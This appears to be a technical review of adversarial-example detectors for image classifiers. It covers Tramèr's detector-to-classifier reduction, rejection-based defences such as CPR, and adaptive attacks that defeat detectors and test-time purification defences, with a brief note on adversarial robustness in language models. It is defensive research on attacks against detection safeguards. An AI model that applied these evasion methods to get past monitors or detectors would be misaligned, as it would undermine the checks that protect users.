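To protect one bit against transmission errors, a sender can send it three times, so that only 000 and 111 are valid messages. A receiver who gets 011 knows there was an error. Since two errors can't turn 000 into 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can instead correct the message by choosing the valid one that differs from it in the fewest places. That works for only one error, because two errors can turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111.

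Richard Hamming's 1950 code, which adds three check bits to every four bits of data, has the same limits because any two of its valid messages also differ in at least three places. In general, if valid messages differ in at least $D$ places, a receiver can detect $D - 1$ errors or correct half that number, rounded down.

Tramèr compares his construction to this way of correcting errors, which coding theorists call minimum distance decoding. A clean image corresponds to a valid message, and the norm of the perturbation to the number of errors. The parallel is imperfect because an engineer chooses valid messages that are far apart, while the designer of a detector can't choose the distances between MNIST digits. Hamming's check bits also let the receiver locate the faulty bit directly, but nobody knows a similarly direct way to find the nearest image that a neural network accepts.

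### Building a detector from a classifier

Tramèr's second construction works in the other direction, turning a classifier into a detector. The detector uses the classifier to label the input $\hat{x}$, then searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the classifier labels differently. It rejects $\hat{x}$ if such an input exists and otherwise outputs the classifier's label. If the classifier has robust risk $\beta$ at $\epsilon/2$, the detector has risk at most $\beta$ and robust risk with detection at most $\beta$ at $\epsilon$.

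If the classifier labels a clean image $x$ correctly, as $y$, under every perturbation up to $\epsilon/2$, the search around $x$ finds no other label and the detector accepts $x$. If some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ also passed the detector, but with a wrong label $\hat{y}$, the classifier would have to give the label $\hat{y}$ to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. But the image halfway between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier would have to label it both $y$ and $\hat{y}$, which is impossible. Tramèr states the theorem for any metric, although this step needs a midpoint. For the l2 and l-infinity norms, the average of the two images is a midpoint.

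In the example with numbers, a classifier that answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards withstands changes of up to 2. The detector built from it is the same as the one above, which rejects everything from 3 up to 7. The classifier correctly labels a slightly unusual clean input of class A, such as 3.5, but the detector rejects it because the search can reach 5.5, which the classifier labels B.

In general, the detector accepts and correctly labels a clean image only if the classifier is robust on it, so the detector's *clean* accuracy equals the classifier's *robust* accuracy. The classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would yield a detector with at least 79% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, but that detector would reject or mislabel 21% of clean images. Converting a detector into a classifier causes no such loss of clean accuracy. Converting a detector with 95% clean accuracy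 and 75% robust accuracy with detection into a classifier, and then back into a detector, may reduce its clean accuracy to 75%.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proposes a similar detector, Counter-Attack, which attacks each input and flags it if the attack succeeds. It searches the full radius $\epsilon$, whereas Tramèr's detector searches only $\epsilon/2$. If $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example made from $x$, then $x$ is a differently labelled input within $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}$, so an exact search always finds such an input. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is not robust at all. However, Counter-Attack also rejects every clean image with a differently labelled input within $\epsilon$, and its robust accuracy with detection is only the classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon$. Tramèr's midpoint argument achieves the classifier's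 robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$, which is usually much higher. Both detectors need a slow search, though a certified classifier makes a fast approximation possible.

### Why the theorem fails for patches

In a patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels in one small region of the image by any amount, as with a sticker on a road sign, but no others. The usual measure of such an attack is the number of adjacent pixels in the patch. Tramèr points out that this measure is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which the proof relies on.

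Suppose that an attacker changes a 5-by-5 square in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the search then changes a 5-by-5 square in the bottom right corner. Each change is a patch of 25 pixels, but the smallest square patch that covers both is the entire image, with 1,024 pixels. Patch size therefore violates the triangle inequality, which would limit the combined patch to 50 pixels. As a result, a detector that withstands any single patch of 50 pixels may still accept the final image with a wrong label.

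*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) uses definitions that show what would be needed instead. For any set of allowed perturbations, it considers all the clean images that could share a perturbed version with $x$. If the attacker can move an image by up to $\gamma$, these are the images within $2\gamma$ of $x$, hence the factor of two. With patches, they are the images that differ from $x$ in up to two patches, anywhere in the picture. Tramèr's three cases still hold with these sets, but they turn a detector that withstands *two* patches into a classifier that withstands one. Designers who claim that their detectors withstand a single patch are not claiming robustness to two.

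### Which limits on classifiers also apply to detectors

Any limit on robust classification that holds however long the classifier runs also applies to detectors at twice the perturbation budget. Tramèr's example is a 2019 theorem by Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors. For certain tasks, any classifier with risk at most $\alpha$ must have robust risk of at least $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon$, so high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. A detector with risk at most $\alpha$ and robust risk with detection below $\beta$ at $2\epsilon$ would yield a classifier that contradicts this theorem, so it can't exist. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's budget as $\epsilon/2$, apparently a slip, since the reduction from detector to classifier halves the budget.) Trade-offs between robustness to different types of perturbation extend to detectors in the same way.

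So do lower bounds on the amount of training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple artificial task with two classes. The points of each class scatter around a centre in $d$ dimensions, following a normal distribution, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. With a suitable amount of scatter, a single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. To get a robust error of at most 1% against l-infinity perturbations of size $\epsilon$, a simple averaging method needs about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a constant factor. More importantly, no method can do much better. With fewer than about

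$$\frac{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples, again up to a constant, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half. Since this includes algorithms with unlimited running time, it includes Tramèr's construction. A detector for the same task that is robust at $2\epsilon$ must therefore see at least as many examples.

Results about the running time of robust classification do not carry over to detection. Researchers have used cryptographic methods to construct artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier takes infeasibly long. A fast, robust detector for such a task would imply only a slow robust classifier, which is consistent with those results. The theorem therefore does not rule out tasks on which detection is easy and robust classification is practically impossible.

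### Whether a slow classifier should surprise anyone

The designer of a detector can accept both theorems and find nothing suspicious in their consequences, because it may not be surprising that the constructed classifier exists in theory. Running it requires searching a region in hundreds or thousands of dimensions for an input that a neural network accepts, and no known algorithm can do this reliably for large networks.

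Tramèr agrees that proving a robust classifier exists means little, since people easily recognise slightly altered images and most researchers therefore already assume that robust classifiers are possible. The reduction also shows how to build one from the detector as it is, with no additional training data. If the detector's results are correct, a long search at test time is enough for this classifier to beat the best adversarially trained ones. Tramèr does not claim to know that this is impossible, but he argues that there is no known way to turn extra computation into robustness, and that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data.

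Tramèr's evidence comes mostly from Schmidt and colleagues. Besides the theorem, they report that a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified its entire training set correctly under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%. Longer training would not obviously have helped, because the network already fit its 50,000 training images and had failed to generalise from them. Tramèr adds that his classifier uses unlimited computation only at test time, which is presumably less useful than having it during training.

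This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. The lower bound is for one artificial distribution, and Schmidt and colleagues give a second that behaves differently. In the second, which they modelled on MNIST, every coordinate is −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or 1 does not, because a small l-infinity perturbation can't change the rounded value. They conclude that l-infinity robustness on MNIST is a particularly easy case. The argument from scarce data is therefore weaker for MNIST, at least for l-infinity attacks. Rounding gives much less protection against an l2 attacker, who can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and flip them completely. Schmidt and colleagues leave l2 robustness to future work.

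Later work on CIFAR-10 also makes it harder to separate data from computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train their best network on 300 million synthetic images. It reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, about three points above the previous record. Because generative models produced the images, computation in a sense improved robustness by supplying the missing data. From smaller training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited data.

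However, all of that computation goes into training. Tramèr's construction does not change the trained network and uses computation only at test time, so the objection needs evidence that test-time computation helps.

The search may also be easier in practice than the theory suggests. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding an adversarial example for a network with the common ReLU units is NP-complete, which means that no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. They then compared seven ordinary attacks with an exact solver on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On average, the nearest adversarial example the attacks found was only 4% further away than the true nearest one on MNIST, and 2% further on CIFAR-10. Their networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and searching for an input that the detector accepts is a somewhat different problem. But if ordinary optimisation works nearly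 as well for that search, a detector's designer could try an approximate version of Tramèr's classifier. An attacker could look for inputs on which the approximate search fails, so a good result would need the same careful testing as any other defence.

### Attempts to gain robustness at test time

Several groups have built defences that do something close to this. They "purify" a suspicious image by moving it towards one that looks more normal to some model, then classify the result. Others adjust the network itself to each input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine such defences with stronger attacks. They found that none significantly improved on ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, although they took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the classifiers they were built on. Four of the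 nine, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Running time | Robust accuracy, as reported | Robust accuracy, re-tested | Same classifier without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Purification with a hand-designed objective | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purification with an energy-based generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
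| Purification with a self-supervised objective | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The energy-based model raised the robust accuracy of an undefended classifier from zero to a third, but it required extra computation. Adversarial training achieves much higher robust accuracy without increasing the running time. When the underlying classifier was already robust, the defences didn't improve it or made it slightly worse.

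The differential-equation layer illustrates how the higher figures came about. Its designers tested the defended classifier on adversarial examples made for the underlying one. The attack program they used returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so many of the "attacked" images were clean. When Croce and colleagues made sure that every image was perturbed, accuracy in this test fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

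Purification with diffusion models looked more promising. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a network trained to turn noise into pictures, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. The process is long and random, which makes it difficult to attack. *ADBM* (2024) reports that earlier tests of DiffPure were too weak, and recommends computing gradients through the whole process and averaging them over many random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that such defences had a robust accuracy of about 47% in tests with full gradients, and 16.8% when experimenters also controlled the randomness.

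A real attacker might not know the random numbers, so 16.8% may understate the defence's security. But it is the more relevant figure for the dispute about computation, because it separates the effect of purification from the effect of unpredictability. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes from tests of this kind that the defence works mostly by evading the attacker's search and has little ability to remove the perturbation.

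*TARO* (2026) offers some more favourable evidence. It describes a purifier that optimises each image at test time. Under an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes, two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the new purifier remained substantially more robust. The attack does not keep to a fixed l2 or l-infinity budget, so the result does not bear directly on Tramèr's theorem. The designers also tested their own defence, and given what happened to the nine earlier defences, it would be unwise to rely on this one before others have attacked it.

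The clearest gains from computation at test time come from language models. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues let two OpenAI models reason for longer before answering (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). In many of their tests, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero without any adversarial training, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues saw similar gains in smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning makes a model less robust when its intermediate steps are exposed (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025). *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when the model is already fairly robust, for instance from adversarial training.

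These results show that Tramèr's general doubt about test-time computation was too broad. They provide less support for the detectors in question, since most of those examine the internal statistics of networks with no adversarial training. For image classifiers under small perturbations, years of work on test-time search have produced only modest gains in robustness, so a detection claim that implies a very large gain still deserves suspicion. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined imply classifiers much more robust than the best available.

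Marro and Lombardi give a theoretical reason to expect more from test-time defences. Training a robust network means finding parameters for which no small perturbation changes the label, which in the worst case is believed to be strictly harder than finding one perturbation that does. Counter-Attack gives the attacker the harder problem. An attacker with a budget larger than $\epsilon$ has to find an input that has the wrong label and has no differently labelled input within $\epsilon$ of it, while the defender only has to run an ordinary attack. This advantage holds only in the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when the attacker's budget is much larger than $\epsilon$. The advantage also comes from rejecting more inputs. Counter-Attack never supplies the correct label for an attacked image, which Tramèr's classifier has to do.

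### When detection and mitigation come apart

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove an equivalence between detection and mitigation that at first seems to remove the problem of the slow search. In their setting, a trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and sends back a batch of inputs, and a defender responds. A defence by detection either flags the batch or accepts the model's answers. A defence by mitigation may replace the answers with better ones. Both must rarely flag ordinary inputs, and no efficient attacker may be able to produce a batch that goes unflagged and receives many wrong answers. For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser show that one kind of defence exists exactly when the other does, and that the conversion preserves running time and the amount of data. They set no limit on perturbation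 size.

Their conversion is fast because a defence by mitigation may also flag inputs, so a detector already meets the definition if it outputs the model's labels along with its own flag. To convert in the other direction, the defender compares the mitigated labels with the model's and flags the batch if too many differ. Both sets of labels are mostly correct on ordinary images, so they mostly agree, while the model's mistakes on attacked images show up as disagreements. Neither conversion produces a classifier that must label every attacked image, so Tramèr's slow search remains the only known way to turn a detector into one.

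Comparing labels works only if each input has a single correct answer. Two good translations of the same sentence may differ in almost every word, so for tasks like this a disagreement is not evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that mitigation is possible but detection is not for a certain generative task. The inputs of this artificial task vary in difficulty, and a valid answer to one input is itself a somewhat harder input. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until it reaches an input that is just too hard for the model, then encrypts that input so that no detector can distinguish it from an ordinary one. But a defender who trained the original model on $K$ examples can draw roughly $\sqrt{K}$ new ones, use this extra data to privately build a slightly stronger model, and answer correctly. The equivalence still applies to labelling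 digits or photographs, because each image has one correct answer.

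## The view that rejection helps when it is trained for and its cost is counted

Robust accuracy with detection, the measure Tramèr uses, lets a detector reject any perturbed image without penalty. Some researchers who add a reject option to adversarially trained classifiers think this is too generous. They agree that rejecting an image is often better than mislabelling it, but they want the underlying classifier to be robust already and the evaluation to penalize each rejection. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may then need a person to set its speed. Jayaram Raghuram, the first author of the JTLA paper, helped lead this later work.

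Assigning a cost to rejection is an old idea. *AbstainGNN* (2026) distinguishes methods that set a cost for each rejection from methods that fix the share of inputs to be answered. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the simplest version with a cost, in which a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed $c$ below 0.5. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to reject whenever the highest class probability is below $1 - c$. If $c = 0.2$, for example, the classifier should answer only when that probability is at least 0.8. This works if the probabilities are accurate, but an attacker can raise the probability of a wrong class.

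### A charge that falls as the perturbation grows

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with not penalizing rejection using confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT). This 2020 method trains a network to be less confident on perturbed images and rejects images with low confidence. On MNIST, with an l-infinity budget of 0.4, CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. Yet an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the test images using perturbations of 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the budget. An ordinary classifier correctly labels most images with perturbations this small.

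To count these failures, Chen and colleagues define a rejection loss $\ell(r)$, the cost of rejecting an image with a perturbation of size $r$. It never increases with $r$, because small perturbations should be easy to classify while large ones may leave rejection as the best option. They use two forms:

$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r) = \mathbb{1}\{r \le \alpha_0 \epsilon\}, \qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t .$$

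The step loss charges the full price up to a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget and nothing beyond it. The ramp loss falls gradually. With a budget of 8/255 and $t = 2$, rejecting a clean image costs 1, rejecting a perturbation of 2/255 costs 0.56, and rejecting one of 8/255 costs nothing. The total robust loss assumes that the attacker picks whichever perturbation does the most damage:

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \max\big(\mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y,\bot\}\},\; \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) = \bot\}\,\ell(d(x,\hat{x}))\big)\Big].$$

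An image's loss is 1 if any perturbation within the attacker's budget gets a wrong label. Otherwise, its loss is the penalty for rejecting the smallest perturbation that the classifier rejects. CCAT's total robust loss on MNIST is 0.245 if only rejections of clean images count, but 0.994 if rejections of perturbations up to 0.02 also count.

The designer of a classifier may not know how much a rejection will harm its users. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a curve, $R^\epsilon_\alpha(f)$, giving the share of images for which an attacker can cause either a rejection within $\alpha\epsilon$ or a wrong label within $\epsilon$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is Tramèr's robust risk with detection, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary robust risk, with every rejection counted as an error. Readers can calculate both kinds of total robust loss from the curve.

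### A rule based on consistent predictions

Chen and colleagues' method, consistent-prediction-based rejection (CPR), checks whether an adversarially trained classifier's predicted label is stable around each input. It runs a short PGD attack against that label within a small radius, rejects the input if the label changes, and otherwise outputs the label. This resembles Tramèr's conversion of a classifier into a detector, but with a quick approximate search instead of an exact one. On CIFAR-10 the search takes ten steps, so each prediction needs ten forward and backward passes plus two ordinary forward passes.

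The theorem behind CPR assumes an exact search. Let $f^*$ be a two-class classifier without a reject option, and let $f_\delta$ reject every input within $\delta\epsilon$ of the boundary between the classes. Then

$$R^\epsilon_\alpha(f_\delta) \le R^{\epsilon'}_{\text{adv}}(f^*), \qquad \epsilon' = \max\{\alpha + \delta,\; 1 - \delta\}\,\epsilon .$$

The two terms in the maximum correspond to the two ways $f_\delta$ can fail on an image. If it rejects a perturbation of size $\alpha\epsilon$, the perturbed image is within $\delta\epsilon$ of the boundary, so the original is within $(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon$ of the boundary. If it accepts a perturbed image with a wrong label, a version of Tramèr's midpoint argument shows that $f^*$ gives the same wrong label to a point at most $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ from the original. In both cases $f^*$ is not robust on the original image at $\epsilon'$.

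The best choice of $\delta$ makes the two terms equal, which gives $\epsilon' = (1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. When rejecting perturbed images carries no penalty ($\alpha = 0$), the classifier needs to be robust only at half the budget, which is Tramèr's factor of two. Chen and colleagues note that their proof includes his theorem as this special case. If rejections are penalized for perturbations up to half the budget, the classifier has to be robust at three quarters of it, and if all rejections are penalized, rejection gives no advantage in radius.

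Tramèr's conversion in the other direction extends in the same way. Suppose a classifier with a reject option never mislabels a perturbation of $x$ up to $\epsilon$ and never rejects one up to $\alpha\epsilon$. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$, a second classifier can search within $(1-\alpha)\epsilon/2$ of the result for an input that the first accepts, and return its label. The search stays within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so any accepted input has the right label. It also reaches within $\alpha\epsilon$ of $x$, where the first classifier rejects nothing, so it always finds an accepted input. Counting rejections against a classifier therefore makes a claim of robustness stronger, because the claim then implies a slow classifier that is robust to perturbations larger than $\epsilon/2$.

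On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the full factor of two would require a radius of 4/255, but CPR would then reject every clean image within that distance of the boundary. Chen and colleagues instead chose a radius of about 1.4/255, at which CPR rejects roughly 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. With an exact search, the theorem would require the classifier to be robust at about 6.6/255 for this radius.

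On MNIST, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 84.7% at a budget of 0.3 but 0% at 0.4. Adding CPR with a radius of 0.1 raised robust accuracy with detection at 0.4 to 90.4%. The theorem predicts a large increase, to at least the network's robust accuracy at 0.3.

### CPR's results under adaptive attacks

Chen and colleagues attacked CPR by looking for perturbed images that it accepts with a wrong label. To find them, they raised the probability of a wrong class both at the perturbed image and at the point where CPR's search ends. They also looked for small perturbations that make CPR reject the image. CPR's search has no usable gradient, so some of these attacks computed gradients as if the search left the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues ran several attacks with different step sizes and restarts, and counted an image as a failure if any of them succeeded.

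The CPR paper compares its method with five earlier ones on CIFAR-10, including CCAT and the simple rule of rejecting low-confidence images. With a budget of 8/255, the same as in training, CPR's total robust loss was at least 12.8% lower than that of any earlier method. At 16/255 it was at least 7.3% lower, the figure in the paper's abstract. These are relative reductions. At 16/255 the best earlier method had a loss of 0.849 and CPR had 0.787, so CPR still fails on most images.

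The strongest attack designed for CPR was modestly more effective than AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on ordinary classifiers. It reduced robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 to 57.4%, compared with 60.7% under AutoAttack. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 test images and trained each network once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

By Tramèr's theorem, CPR's result implies that a slow classifier with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. Ordinary adversarial training already does better, so the result doesn't imply a breakthrough in classification.

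### Training the rejector together with the classifier

CPR trains the classifier to be robust but does not train it to reject. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a rejector. It starts from the true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When the network's highest probability is above one half, the true confidence is above one half if the predicted label is right and below one half if it is wrong. For example, if a network gives an attacked image of a truck a probability of 0.7 for "frog" and 0.2 for "truck", its confidence is 0.7 but its true confidence is 0.2.

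Computing the true confidence requires the correct label, which is unknown at test time. Pang and colleagues add a small network $A(x)$ that learns to estimate it on adversarial examples during training, by scaling down the ordinary confidence:

$$\text{rectified confidence}(x) = \max_l f(x)_l \cdot A(x).$$

For the truck, $A$ should be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A theorem by Pang and colleagues shows that right and wrong labels can still be separated if $A$ is accurate enough and the confidence threshold is somewhat higher. But $A$ has to be accurate on attacked images, which is itself a robust learning problem. Pang and colleagues report that only about half of the adversarial examples in one of their experiments met the theorem's conditions.

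Rectified confidence improved accuracy only slightly in practice. On CIFAR-10, under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, it gave 58.21%, compared with 57.30% for ordinary confidence. Both figures cover only accepted images, at a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly labelled images. In a similar test with a 10-step attack, true confidence would have given 88.75%, so rectified confidence missed most of the possible gain.

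Pang and colleagues also tested detectors that use internal statistics. On an adversarially trained network, Feinman and colleagues' density score and Ma and colleagues' LID gave accuracies of 53.12% and 54.92% on accepted images, worse than ordinary confidence did. On a network without adversarial training, confidence did not help. Accuracy under a 10-step attack was 0.18% with it, compared with 0.22% when nothing was rejected.

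Two figures are more favourable but need careful interpretation. Accuracy on accepted images under AutoAttack was 84.32%, but many of the images in that test were clean, as in the original test of the differential-equation layer. On CIFAR-10, defeating both the classifier and the rejector took an average l2 perturbation of 3.28, compared with 0.87 for the classifier alone, but the attack had to exceed the median score of the training images, a threshold that would reject about half of them.

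*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) trains a separate detector for each class. The frog detector, for example, learns to accept clean images of frogs and reject images of other classes, including those an attacker has altered to make the detector accept them. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks the label and the detector for that class decides whether to accept the image. In the other, the detector with the highest score determines the label, and the system rejects the image if that score is low.

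Yin and colleagues trained detectors on MNIST with l-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 0.5 and l2 budgets of 2.5 and 5, and on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They measured how large a perturbation had to be, on average, for every attack to get past a detector that accepts 95% of clean images. The average l2 norm was 5.65 on MNIST, compared with 3.68 for the best earlier detector, and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.1. When they measured classification errors, they counted every rejected perturbed image as handled correctly.

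*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes the design as simple and its evaluation as quite appropriate, and reports that the defence was at first expected to hold. But the original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, when it only needed to fool the detector for the class the system would output. The paper corrects this by targeting each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 5% false positives, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a separate classifier and from 55% to 37% for the other. Even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training, which has no reject option. One likely reason is that the true class's detector never sees attacked images of its own class during training.

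In Chen and colleagues' tests at 8/255, training a rejector also helped less than CPR's stability check. Pang and colleagues' method reached 48.8% robust accuracy with detection, compared with 50.0% for an adversarially trained network that rejects low-confidence images and 56.7% for one that uses CPR. The evidence for robust training is therefore much stronger than the evidence for training the rejector.

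### Better answers or cheaper mistakes

CPR either keeps the classifier's label or rejects the image, so it can help only by replacing wrong labels with rejections. The value of doing this depends on how the rejections are counted, as Chen and colleagues' figures at the training budgets (8/255 and 0.3) show. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under perturbation.

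| Dataset and training | No rejection | CPR, rejecting perturbed images is free | CPR, every rejection is an error | Break-even cost of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.6% | 56.7% | at most 44.4% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7% | 57.1% | at most 45.9% | 0.75 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84.7% | 96.1% | at most 12.3% | 0.14 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3% | 95.8% | at most 0.4% | 0.07 |

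The last column follows from the other three if rejecting any perturbed image counts as the same fraction of an error and rejecting a clean image counts as a full error. In the first row, rejection gains 9.1 points when rejecting a perturbed image doesn't count as an error, and counting it as a full error takes away 12.3, so the two cancel when it counts as 9.1/12.3, or 0.74, of an error. On CIFAR-10, CPR is worthwhile if such a rejection counts as less than about three quarters of an error. On MNIST the fraction has to be very small, because an attacker can make CPR reject most images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

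The sizes of the rejected perturbations also matter. On CIFAR-10, CPR's total robust loss with TRADES stays at 0.429, to three decimal places, when rejecting perturbations of up to a fifth of the budget counts as an error, so CPR avoids CCAT's fault of rejecting barely changed images. But when the penalty for rejection falls linearly as the perturbation grows, CPR's loss on MNIST is about 0.29, compared with 0.095 for TRADES with low-confidence rejection.

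CPR also rejects 9.57% of clean CIFAR-10 images, including many that the classifier mislabels. The adversarially trained network labels 84.8% of clean images correctly without CPR and about 80.5% with it, although accuracy on the accepted images rises to 89.1%.

Pang and colleagues report accuracy on accepted images, which can rise while the number of correct answers falls. Suppose a classifier labels 536 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, and a rejector removes 27 of these and 84 that were mislabeled. Accuracy rises from 53.6% on all 1,000 images to 57.3% on the remaining 889, but the number of correct answers falls to 509.

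These results support the designers of detectors on one point, that recognising an unreliable label can be easier than finding the right one at the same perturbation budget. They also fit Tramèr's argument, since CPR extends the robustness a network already has, and by at most a factor of two in radius. The CIFAR-10 gain of eight or nine points is useful, but larger networks and more data have produced larger gains. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 74% at 8/255 without rejecting any inputs, although it was far larger than the 20-layer networks used with CPR.

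An experimenter has to keep the network and the attack the same to tell how much of a gain comes from training. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind for robust classifiers that reject uncertain inputs. It uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity norm and 128/255 in l2 norm, and AutoAttack as the main test. Each comparison fixes the architecture, data augmentation and amount of training, and varies only the training objective and its settings.

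## Whether the attacks came close to the worst case

The lower bound on robust accuracy with detection holds only if the false-negative rate was measured with the strongest attack within the budget. Most detector designers measured that rate with fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues designed an attack on JTLA itself, so their result depends on how strong that attack was.

### JTLA's adaptive attack

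JTLA judges an image by the classes of its nearest neighbours at each layer of the network. The attack in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* therefore tries to replace neighbours from the true class $c$ with neighbours from a wrong class $c'$. A neighbour count changes in jumps, which gives a gradient search nothing to follow, so Raghuram and colleagues use a smoothed count. Each reference image $x_n$ contributes a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks as its representation gets further from that of the attacked image $\hat{x}$:

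$$K_i(\hat{x}) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{n:\,c_n = i} \exp\!\big(-d(f_\ell(\hat{x}), f_\ell(x_n))^2 / \sigma_\ell^2\big).$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, and $\sigma_\ell$ sets how quickly a contribution falls off with distance. The attack then minimises

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\big(\log K_c(\hat{x}) - \log K_{c'}(\hat{x})\big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and $\lambda$ sets how much the neighbours matter relative to the perturbation's size. The target $c'$ is always the class with the second-highest probability under the network. For each image, the attack uses ten rounds of bisection to find the smallest $\lambda$ that works, and each search may take up to 1,000 gradient steps. The attacker knows the network completely but the detector only in part, and may not know the rejection threshold or the choice of layers, for example.

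The search is extensive, but its objective has weaknesses. The smoothed count adds up neighbours over all layers before taking the logarithm, so success at one layer can hide failure at another. Suppose JTLA uses 37 neighbours at each of five layers, and an attacked image has only target-class neighbours at three layers and only true-class neighbours at the other two. The totals are 111 and 74, so the target class scores higher under the attack's objective. But JTLA tests each layer separately, and two layers would have no neighbours from the predicted class. The logarithm of a sum also responds mainly to its largest terms, so the search concentrates most on layers where target-class images are already close. An appendix to the paper describes an objective that takes the logarithm layer by layer, which would reduce this problem, but the experiments used the version above.

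Raghuram and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the initially correct label, whether or not it gets past the detector. The bisection therefore settles on the smallest $\lambda$ that changes the label, which is also the setting that gives the neighbours the least weight. Someone trying to evade JTLA would continue until JTLA accepted the image, and would probably add JTLA's p-values or final score to the objective, which contains neither.

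A worst-case attacker could also try all nine wrong classes as targets instead of one. The choice of target can matter a lot, as it did in the re-evaluation of Yin and colleagues' detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and keeping the best result for each image.

### What "norm 8.9" refers to

Tramèr summarises JTLA's MNIST result as an FNR of at most 5% at an FPR of at most 20%, for adaptive attacks with an l2 norm of up to 8.9. The experiment did not show that an attacker who could change every image by up to 8.9 would still fail at least 95% of the time, although the summary reads that way.

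JTLA's adaptive attack has no perturbation budget. It searches for a small perturbation, whose norm varies from image to image. To plot detection performance against the norm, Raghuram and colleagues sort the attacked images by norm and calculate twelve points. Each point covers all the clean images and every attacked image up to a cut-off norm, which is shown on the horizontal axis. A point at 8.9 therefore includes every image with a perturbation norm of 1, 3 or 5.

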